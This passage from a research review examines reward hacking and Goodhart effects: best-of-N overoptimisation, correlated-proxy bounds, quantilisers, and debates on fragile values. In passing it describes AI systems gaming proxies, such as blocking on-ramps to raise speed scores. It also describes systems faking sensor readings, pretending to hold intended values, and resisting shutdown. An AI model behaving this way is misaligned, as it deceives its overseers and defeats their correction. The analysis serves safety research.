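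*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) draws the corresponding conclusion about bad behaviour in language models, such as flattering the user. Best-of-N amplifies bad responses that are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. If a reward model scored many bad responses too highly but ranked them all below the best good ones, best-of-N would not amplify them.

Reward models often err in less than the worst possible way, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this to design a pessimistic version of best-of-N that adapts to the errors. Another approach is to pick a response at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. In the experiments in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), this helped when the reward model was poor. The same paper gives a bound on the loss of ordinary best-of-N that grows with the reward model's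 largest error, which is the uniform error used in the original proof.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) questioned whether the earlier lower bounds matter in practice. Developers often judge a language model by its win rate, which is how often people prefer its response to another, and they train reward models on similar comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measured the proxy's error by how often it picks the worse of two typical responses. They proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The cases behind the earlier lower bounds rely on rare, high-reward responses, which hardly affect the win rate.

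This is reassuring about typical responses but not about rare disasters. Suppose a selection rule returns an excellent response 99 times out of 100 and a catastrophic one once. Its win rate is about 99 per cent however bad the catastrophe is. Sriraman and Block show that a small error in comparisons doesn't guarantee a small loss in average reward. People who argue that value is fragile worry about how bad the outcome is, so average reward is the more relevant measure for them.

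Sriraman and Block also found that best-of-N can do worse as N grows, even when measured by win rate. To fix this, they draw N responses and return one at random from the top N/M. This is a kind of quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from its top-scoring options. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, it picks from the 100 highest-scoring responses. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

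### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

All these bounds assume that the proxy's scores are close to the true values on familiar options, but many proxies don't use the same units as the true values. A traffic planner might reward cars for high average speed when she cares about short journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that occur under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

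Some earlier work on robust reinforcement learning assumed that the proxy is within a constant of the true reward everywhere, which is the premise of the 2ε bound. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that assumption because, in many realistic cases, the two can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy, so they compare the outcome with the status quo rather than with the best available option.

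Let G′ be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem states that

G ≥ [G′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. To see why, split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that has no correlation with it. Under the base policy, the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

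Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations and its χ² is 5, the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of about 0.8 standard deviations. If another policy raises the proxy by 3 standard deviations and its χ² is 109, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than about 4.1 standard deviations. The policy with the higher proxy score has the worse guarantee because it departs much further from familiar behaviour.

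For an agent that acts over many steps, the way we measure this departure matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. A common alternative compares only the actions each policy would choose in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual looks similar when only actions are compared, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based on actions alone fails to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward.

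They tested their method in five settings:

- **Traffic:** a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic on a motorway. The proxy rewards average speed, while the true reward depends on journey times.
- **Pandemic:** a government sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** a system gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
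- **Language model:** a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a simple grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In the traffic simulation, the unrestrained agent learned to block the on-ramps. Motorway traffic then moved freely, which raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramps stayed stuck. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Higher rewards are better.

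| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents that optimised the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in all five settings, while those with the penalty did better in all five. In the traffic and glucose settings, the penalised agent achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic setting it achieved only about 11 per cent, so staying close to familiar behaviour prevented a disaster but gave up most of the possible benefit.

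We can't infer from these results how common reward hacking is, because the traffic, pandemic and glucose settings came from earlier research that had already used them as examples of it. Laidlaw and colleagues also report the best penalty strength for each setting as judged by the true reward, which a real designer couldn't observe.

### The worst reward consistent with the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended this work by asking which true reward would be worst for the agent. Many different rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy under the base policy. Their agent maximises its reward on the assumption that an adversary picks the worst of these after seeing the agent's policy. They found a formula for the adversary's choice, and it leads to the bound

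G ≥ rG′ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G′²).

In the example with r = 0.8, the milder policy now has a guaranteed gain of 1 standard deviation instead of about 0.8, and the extreme policy can lower the true reward by at most 3.6 instead of 4.1. The new bound gives a better estimate of how much the agent could gain or lose, but it guarantees an improvement in exactly the same cases as the old one, when G′ is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²).

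Both bounds require that the agent never does anything the base policy never does. The correlation places no limit on rewards in states the base policy never reaches, so the adversary could make them arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still sometimes entered such states. The method uses a second network to estimate how far the agent has departed from the base policy, and that network was undertrained. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

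Across the test settings, Liu and colleagues report that their agents did better under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward. They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, so the agent can be less cautious. But the advantage shrank when the true reward included features that weren't available to the agent during training.

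The designer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the right value. If the real correlation is lower than the designer assumes, the guarantee may not hold.

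### Measurements of overoptimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the rise and fall of true reward before most of this theory existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they avoided the cost of collecting huge numbers of human judgements by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. Overoptimisation occurred with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

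For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in true reward is d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy model's size and how much data it learned from. The formula implies that the gain peaks and then falls to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. Beyond that point, the agent would do worse than the original model. Rafailov and colleagues later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

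A more accurate reward model doesn't always prevent this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason before they give a score. On validation tasks, these consistently beat models that give only an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once researchers optimised a language model against the reward models. This can happen because η measures errors on familiar responses, while the loss depends on errors on the responses that optimisation selects.

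Optimisation can also do harm close to the training data if the proxy is poor there. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The responses grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The proxy had almost no correlation with accuracy during training, so this is not a case of a good proxy failing only on unfamiliar options.

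More recent measurements suggest that the peak moves later as the data improves, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. At N = 8,192, the coverage coefficient is about 4,100 without ties, so a proxy with η = 0.01 could misjudge the chosen responses by up to 0.64 on average.

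An agent's highest true reward, reached at the best N, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, the logarithm without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57.1 per cent. The pattern also held when the gold model's judgements were noisy and when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a softer form of optimisation.

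Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Each response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. If every response is a possible answer to the prompt, no agent can beat the average response by more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the original model. If K is the smaller quantity, the agent can gain from optimising harder. If the data are the limit, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and may exploit errors in the proxy. Doubling the ceiling set by the data would require raising M to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

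In this model, when a faulty proxy leads an agent away from the data, the agent gets an average response. It loses everything it could have gained by optimising, but on average ends up no worse off than before. In Carlsmith's sketch of Extremal Goodhart, the agent also does no better than it would by choosing at random, but a random choice there is almost worthless. In the traffic simulation, the agent did worse than the status quo for a different reason: the proxy favoured the behaviour that did the harm.

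## Must an agent seek out the options its proxy scores highest?

In the traffic simulation, the agent learned to block the on-ramps because its training favoured whatever raised the proxy. Some machine-learning systems don't search for the highest-scoring option. A face generator, for example, learns what photographs of faces look like and produces another one. A proxy with a few enormous errors might do little harm in such a system, because the system would rarely come across them.

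### Faces with noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) again compared human values to faces. She argued that forgetting boredom when writing down human values is like a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory, and that software that learns from many examples tends to make smaller mistakes. She showed eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist that she had not selected for quality, and reported that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

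Grace thought that an AI system that learned her values as well as this software learns faces would plausibly carry them out better than she does. The gap between learned and human values could be large, in her view, because a finite set of examples leaves room for error, or because a system might pretend to have the intended values until it was free to pursue its own. She expected the gap to be very small if the system wasn't pretending. People also learn many of their values from examples and end up disagreeing somewhat, so an AI system might differ from you no more than another person does.

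Nate Soares replied that someone should wake him when the "maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant the image that scores highest as a face, whereas the website shows typical faces.

The argument that followed depended on how the website's software works. The software has two neural networks. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator scores how much an image resembles a real photograph. During training, the generator learns to make images that the discriminator can't distinguish from photographs. After training, the website needs only the generator.

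One commenter thought Soares was confused, since the natural way to ask a generator for its most face-like face is to set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value. The commenter did this with similar software and got a normal face. Another replied that the most probable output is the wrong thing to look at, since the most probable essay is a single word or the same word repeated. Somebody who wants a very good essay needs a reliable way to tell how good an essay is.

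A third participant replied that modern systems can combine the two abilities. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, can produce typical images while a second network steers it towards the kind of image the user wants. An AI system could perhaps plan similarly, by generating realistic futures and steering towards good ones. Soares's defender accepted that this keeps images realistic, but thought it did so by giving up quality for typicality. The defender predicted that if a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces were steered towards faces, any it produced would be nightmarish. The defender thought that most good futures, like faces in this example, are unlike anything in the training data.

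### Jenner and Treutlein's response

AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein accepted the 2ε bound in their response to Grace and agreed that some small differences in values are harmless, but they expect a different kind of error. For example, people might reward an AI system for outcomes that look good on their sensors. This reward is right in ordinary situations, but it is also high if the system hacks the sensors to show a reassuring picture. Grace had written that she couldn't describe a utility function that was disastrous yet close enough to the human one for training to produce it. The sensor reward is a fair candidate, although it is close only in that it agrees with human values in ordinary cases.

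More examples of the same kind wouldn't remove the error. Jenner and Treutlein point out that even a perfect prediction of which outcomes people would say they prefer would be unsafe to optimise, because people would approve of bad outcomes if they saw only what hacked sensors showed them. Although anyone can see whether a picture looks like a face, nobody can reliably tell whether a complicated plan will turn out well.

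They also argued that the faces show only that AI systems can imitate existing examples, and nobody has examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimise against a learned score, but the image that a face discriminator scores highest is not a face. They think a system that succeeds at a task all of humanity currently can't do must, almost by definition, do it in a new and strange way.

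This last step seems too quick as a general rule, because a system can improve on typical human work by choosing the best of many ordinary attempts. It is unclear how far this can go, but it probably won't be enough for something like preventing all diseases, which is one of the goals they expect people to set.

### What each method does with an error

Let δ be the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that a generated image is in the set and the probability that a real photograph is. A generated image is then at most δ more likely to be malformed than a real photograph. If δ is 0.001, that is at most one extra malformed face in a thousand, whatever the malformed faces look like. The same reasoning applies to plans. If each plan is worth between 0 and 1, one drawn from the learned distribution is worth at most δ less on average than one drawn from the original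 distribution.

Sampling preserves the average quality of the data in its outputs. An agent that searches for the image with the highest learned score lacks this protection, because maximising selects images whose scores are too high. If one malformed image in a trillion has the top score, and the agent can find it, the agent chooses it every time.

Both behaviours appeared when Huang and colleagues tested language models on grade-school mathematics. Letting Mistral-7B answer once is sampling, and its accuracy doesn't depend on any reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was less accurate than answering once when the weakest reward model scored them, but much more accurate when the best one did, so searching for a high score does not always lead to a bad answer.

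Many systems fall between sampling and maximising. Cross and colleagues' optimiser simply samples when its optimising power, k, is 0 and comes close to maximising when k is large. In the dispute over Grace's essay, a commenter who largely agreed with her reported similar behaviour in planning programs based on diffusion models, where increasing the scorer's influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

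Other readers noticed another gap in Grace's argument. A face generator that fails once in a million times is excellent, because a visitor can reload the page. An AI system that makes a million decisions, any of which could be catastrophic and irreversible, needs a much lower failure rate, even if it only samples.

### Values that nobody maximises

Alex Turner denies that an agent with values must search for whatever those values rate highest, a premise that Grace's critics and many of their opponents share. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son cares about doing what she would evaluate as hard work. This gives him a reason to look for plans that would fool her, so her judgement has to be right about every plan he can think of. In the other version, he cares about working hard. He has no reason to look for ways to fool her or himself, because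 that would not get any work done.

Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions. A person who values candy might have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when she sees it or planning a trip to the shop when she is hungry. She could lose many of these habits and still value candy. The habits determine which plans she considers, and she doesn't have to maximise any quantity inside her head. Turner therefore doubts that a brain contains the kind of True Name Wentworth hopes to find, a formula for someone's values that would remain accurate under unlimited optimisation.

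Turner sketches how such an agent might plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes, and adopts the first one it expects to produce more of what it values, say diamonds. It repeats this until it can't think of an improvement. The agent can still overestimate a plan, but the size of the mistake depends on how widely it searches. Suppose the available plans are equally good and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best out of three is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking out of a million by about 4.9. Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid lines of thought it expects to deceive it, because deceiving itself wouldn't produce diamonds.

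Rohin Shah raised the most serious objection to this view. He argued that considering only a few plans doesn't make an agent safe, because a capable agent must have some powerful way of coming up with them, and that process might aim at the wrong thing. He worries that training will instil the wrong values, not that it will fail to instil a habit. People might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones during training and reward the agent for making them. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and later find that it is filling the universe with clear quartz. The quartz-making agent values the wrong thing and pursues it as competently as Turner's agent would pursue diamonds, without fooling anyone or exploiting an error in its own judgement.

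Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values, and that many of the standard arguments that imperfect values lead to doom apply only to agents that optimise somebody's evaluations. He is probably right that separating the evaluation from the goal adds a way to fail. But Shah's example has a large error in the goal itself, and Turner's account of planning doesn't reduce that error.

An agent with many separate habits might also become a maximiser over time, if it settled conflicts among them by adopting a single utility function. Turner accepts that many such agents would end up this way, but he argued that this needn't be a disaster in the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a criticism by Soares. An agent that chooses mostly by how many diamonds will result would reject a utility function that would lead it to produce none. That protects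 diamonds when the agent later revises its values, if it valued diamonds to begin with.

### Quantilisers

An engineer could also build an agent that limits its own search. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantiliser. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause a crash if that made the most money.

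A quantiliser begins with a base distribution, such as the strategies human traders use. It ranks the strategies by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 10 per cent if q = 0.1), and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how common each is in the base distribution. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that q = 1 amounts to imitation, while a q close to 0 amounts to choosing the best-scoring strategy the traders ever use.

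A quantiliser makes no strategy more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which strategies are harmful. The coverage coefficient is also at most 1/q, so if the proxy has a root-mean-square error of η, its average error on the quantiliser's choices is at most η/√q.

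Suppose the proxy's predicted profits for the traders' strategies follow a bell curve with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $1 million. One strategy in 100,000 causes a crash that costs $1 billion, so the expected harm of a random strategy is $10,000. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, assuming the proxy omits this harm but is otherwise accurate.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average predicted profit | Maximum expected harm | Guaranteed average |
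|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.75 | 0.10 | 2.65 |
| 2% | 3.42 | 0.50 | 2.92 |
| 1% | 3.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.37 | 10.00 | −5.63 |

Each halving of q doubles the maximum harm but adds less profit than the one before. If an excellent and harmless strategy makes up one in a billion of the base distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it, however highly the proxy scores it. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher proxy score under the same limit on how much likelier any option can become. A designer who wants a higher score must therefore accept a weaker guarantee or find a better base distribution.

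*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. It also asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, but a quantiliser using that distribution will almost never do anything that people almost never do, so Jenner and Treutlein's point about superhuman tasks applies here too.

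The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten steps 10 billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution, even though every step is fairly ordinary. Treating whole plans as the options avoids this, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

Carey considered proxies that leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half the base options have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 does 100 of harm every time. The limit on expected harm still holds, because the base distribution's expected harm is 50 when the benefits aren't counted. Carey showed that if the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

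He also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations. The proxy for a car between two hills was how far right it went, and the proxy for a hopping robot was how far forward it leaned. In a pinball game, the proxy was the score, although the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. Agents that optimised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilisers did better than these agents on every task. They clearly beat plain imitation with the robot, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

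A quantiliser can do well without demonstrations if errors are rare among the high-scoring options. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explores every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those with a high observed reward. If 100 states appear to be worth at least 0.9 and one of them is really worth 0, the agent gets at least 0.89 on average. A maximiser gets 0 if the faulty state has the highest observed reward.

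### How hard will advanced agents optimise?

Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone forces an agent to extremes. He doesn't think there is a strong enough argument to be very confident that all sophisticated agents will come to resemble utility maximisers, the usual picture of a powerful agent. An agent might care about how it acts as well as about outcomes. It might also get 99 per cent of the utility available to it from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent, so it would have much less to gain by taking everything.

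Carlsmith also worries that paperclips make the conclusion seem easier to reach than it is, because they are so far from anything people value. Suppose an AI system instead tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd concepts of all three. With modest optimisation, it may behave much like a system with the right concepts. Carlsmith thinks that optimisation has to be extreme to some degree before the two systems diverge, and that nobody has worked out how extreme.

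Grace points out that exact utility maximisation requires too much computation for any physical agent, so every real agent falls short of it, some by a long way. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules for what to do in each situation. It would reliably produce a tidy house without looking for strange new ways to get one. If maximisers tend to do damage, she argues, customers have a reason to prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

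Jenner and Treutlein reply that competition makes tasks harder. An AI system that places advertisements well might win an election, but once the other party has one too, winning requires something better. They agree that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to bad outcomes, but think that people may fail to notice the damage, or that methods that work on weaker systems may suddenly fail on stronger ones. Even an agent with a limited goal, such as making a few trillion paperclips, may fight anyone who might switch it off before it finishes.

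The standard reason to expect extreme optimisation is that if an agent wants more of something and can get it, settling for less is worse by its own standards. An agent with inconsistent preferences also works against itself, which gives it a reason to make them consistent. Grace doubts that this pressure always leads to a sensible utility function. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It could try to fix the problem by valuing oranges and pears equally, but its preferences would still go in a circle.

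A less optimised future is worse according to the function the agent optimises, but not necessarily according to the true utility. This distinction answers Carlsmith, who is himself drawn to the standard reason and asks how a less optimised future could be desirable when "less optimised" seems to mean worse. In the trading example, keeping the top 2 per cent of strategies guarantees a much better result than keeping the top 0.1 per cent, although the predicted profit is lower. An agent that fully trusted its proxy would have no reason of its own to keep the larger fraction, so its designers would have to build in that restraint and make sure the agent didn't remove it.

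## Is fragility a claim about error on unfamiliar states?

If an agent maximises its proxy and loses a great deal, the 2ε bound implies that the proxy was badly wrong about at least one option. Wentworth thinks such errors occur where an agent leaves the region in which its proxy worked well. The argument for fragility that fits his view has five steps:

1. Designers train a proxy on familiar options.
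2. An agent that optimises the proxy strongly chooses an unfamiliar option.
3. The proxy is very inaccurate about unfamiliar options.
4. It overrates the one the agent chooses.
5. That option has little true value.

The last two steps don't follow from the third. Suppose the best familiar option is worth 10, the proxy scores it correctly, and the agent then gains one new option worth 100. If the proxy scores the new option at 0, the agent ignores it and misses a gain of 90, but is no worse off than before. If the proxy scores it at 1,000, the error is 900, yet the agent picks the best option and loses nothing. The error leads to disaster only if the new option is bad, for example if it is worth −100 but scores 1,000.

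Selection partly supports the fourth step, since the highest-scoring of many options is probably overrated. The fifth step needs a separate premise about how good the overrated options actually are.

The second step depends on what the agent can do. A program that plays the Atari game Breakout can only move a paddle. Unless it finds a bug, it never reaches a situation where it can score highly without playing skilfully, however hard it optimises.

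"Unfamiliar" can also mean "never tested" or "unlike anything tested". *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, an informal account of work by Cross and colleagues, describes a world with continuously many states and a proxy with a thin spike added at the worst one. The researchers prove that a disastrous proxy like this can pass any test that allows some disagreement on a small share of states. The state under the spike may differ from a tested one only in the position of a few atoms. Smoothness would rule out such spikes near tested states, so only distant ones would remain a concern.

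The researchers say they proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. One could try to estimate that likelihood by treating simpler functions as more probable, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. The researchers report that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small, so the third step needs evidence about real learning methods.

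### What the tails of the error decide

Several researchers have worked out when the last two steps hold if a proxy's score is the true utility plus a random error. They model strong optimisation as choosing at random among the options that score above some threshold, then raising the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the score stays informative among the top options and true utility approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the score stops being informative, but true utility still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, true utility stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

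The outcome depends largely on how common extreme errors are. Suppose true utilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow an independent bell curve of the same width. Options that score above 20 then have an average true utility of about 10. About half of their score is error, but raising the cutoff always raises the average true utility of the options that pass it.

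Now suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. An error of more than 20 occurs once in 8,000 options, while a true utility of more than 20 occurs less than once in 10^88. A score above 20 is therefore almost always due to error, and the options that reach it have an average true utility of about 0.15. As the threshold rises, this average falls towards 0, the average true utility of all options.

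*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. When the error is independent of true utility and has a light tail, so that extreme errors are very rare, true utility can grow without limit as optimisation increases. When the error has a heavy tail and the tail of true utility is sufficiently lighter, true utility returns to its starting level. The paper calls this second outcome catastrophic, but the agent does no worse on average than before it optimised, so whether the name fits depends on what a typical option is worth.

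True utility can also level off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, considered true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow an exponential distribution. True utility rises to 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, or to about 0.58 if the average error is 1, and goes no higher however hard the agent optimises.

They also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.99, choosing from less than about the top 14 per cent of options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. If the errors are instead independent and normally distributed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until one selects roughly the top option in 50 billion. A designer who knows only the correlation can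 therefore predict very little about the effects of strong optimisation.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. In the power-law example, an error above a million occurs once in 10^18 options. An agent that seeks out such an option once in 100,000 choices, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15, but its KL divergence from its original behaviour is only about 0.0003. Its coverage coefficient is about 100 million, so the chi-squared penalty would be large.

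Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model approximately followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. An automated search found a string of text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making it appear 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of more than 13 from the chat model. This is mildly reassuring for those reward models, although Kwa and colleagues' positive result requires the errors to be independent of true utility, and they think this is probably not the case.

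### When errors favour bad options

Independence matters because it prevents the error from favouring bad options. A plan that shows people a faked sensor reading, as in Jenner and Treutlein's example, can score higher than any honest plan because it doesn't have to produce the result.

Majka and El-Mhamdi studied two kinds of dependence. In the first, true utility and error together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Writing a and b for their variances and c for their covariance, options that score above a high threshold m have an average true utility of about

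m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This grows with m if the true utility varies more than the error. More generally, it falls only if a + c is negative, and then the proxy is already negatively correlated with true utility among ordinary options. A designer could notice that by checking them, so this isn't a good proxy that fails only at the extremes.

In their second case, true utility is never below 0 and averages 1, and options with low true utility tend to have the largest errors. With one setting of their model, options that score above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001, or about 0.000001 with a lighter tail. Average true utility falls faster with a lighter tail here because a large error is even stronger evidence that the option is bad. So the weight of the tail doesn't reliably measure danger unless one also knows how error and utility are related.

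El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a case in which true utility falls without limit as the agent becomes more selective. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but extreme errors are most common among the worst options. A designer could measure the typical error separately for good and bad options, find no difference, and still get this decline in true utility.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which true reward rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers. The fact that a proxy is imperfect does not determine by itself which of these will happen.

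Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They point out that the favourable results need narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish what usually happens. The results in which true utility falls to its minimum also need special conditions, and our inability to rule those conditions out isn't evidence that they hold.

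### Why the chosen option might be worthless

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the strongest formal support for the fifth step. They consider a highly capable agent that knows how its environment works and maximises a proxy for the designer's reward. They assume that optimising a meaningless objective usually leads to an almost worthless outcome, while incompetent behaviour leaves the world roughly as it was. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one that pursues a random goal may rearrange everything.

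They also assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so nothing about one outcome's reward can be inferred from another's. They prove that a proxy can then lead to an acceptable average reward V only if it contains at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. The term p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with a probability close to the value of a meaningless objective.

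For example, suppose V is 0.5, the second coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That would be feasible, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer would need to list millions or billions of outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

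This proof depends heavily on the independence assumption. If people dislike suffering in every possible future, the agent can learn something about all of those futures from a short message about suffering. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version in which outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, but the clusters are still independent of one another. Values that follow a pattern across clusters might take much less information to convey.

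They also prove that a proxy with any information at all can improve on the status quo if the agent's optimisation is limited enough and the available starting policies aren't all equally good. Their model is a version of the five-step argument. A proxy built from a limited message is unreliable for most outcomes, and a capable agent will choose among those outcomes too.

### A proxy that leaves something out

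A proxy may also be wrong about familiar options. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. The agent's proxy includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and because resources are limited, beyond some point the agent can't raise one attribute without lowering another.

Their first theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the agent's proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could get a higher score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

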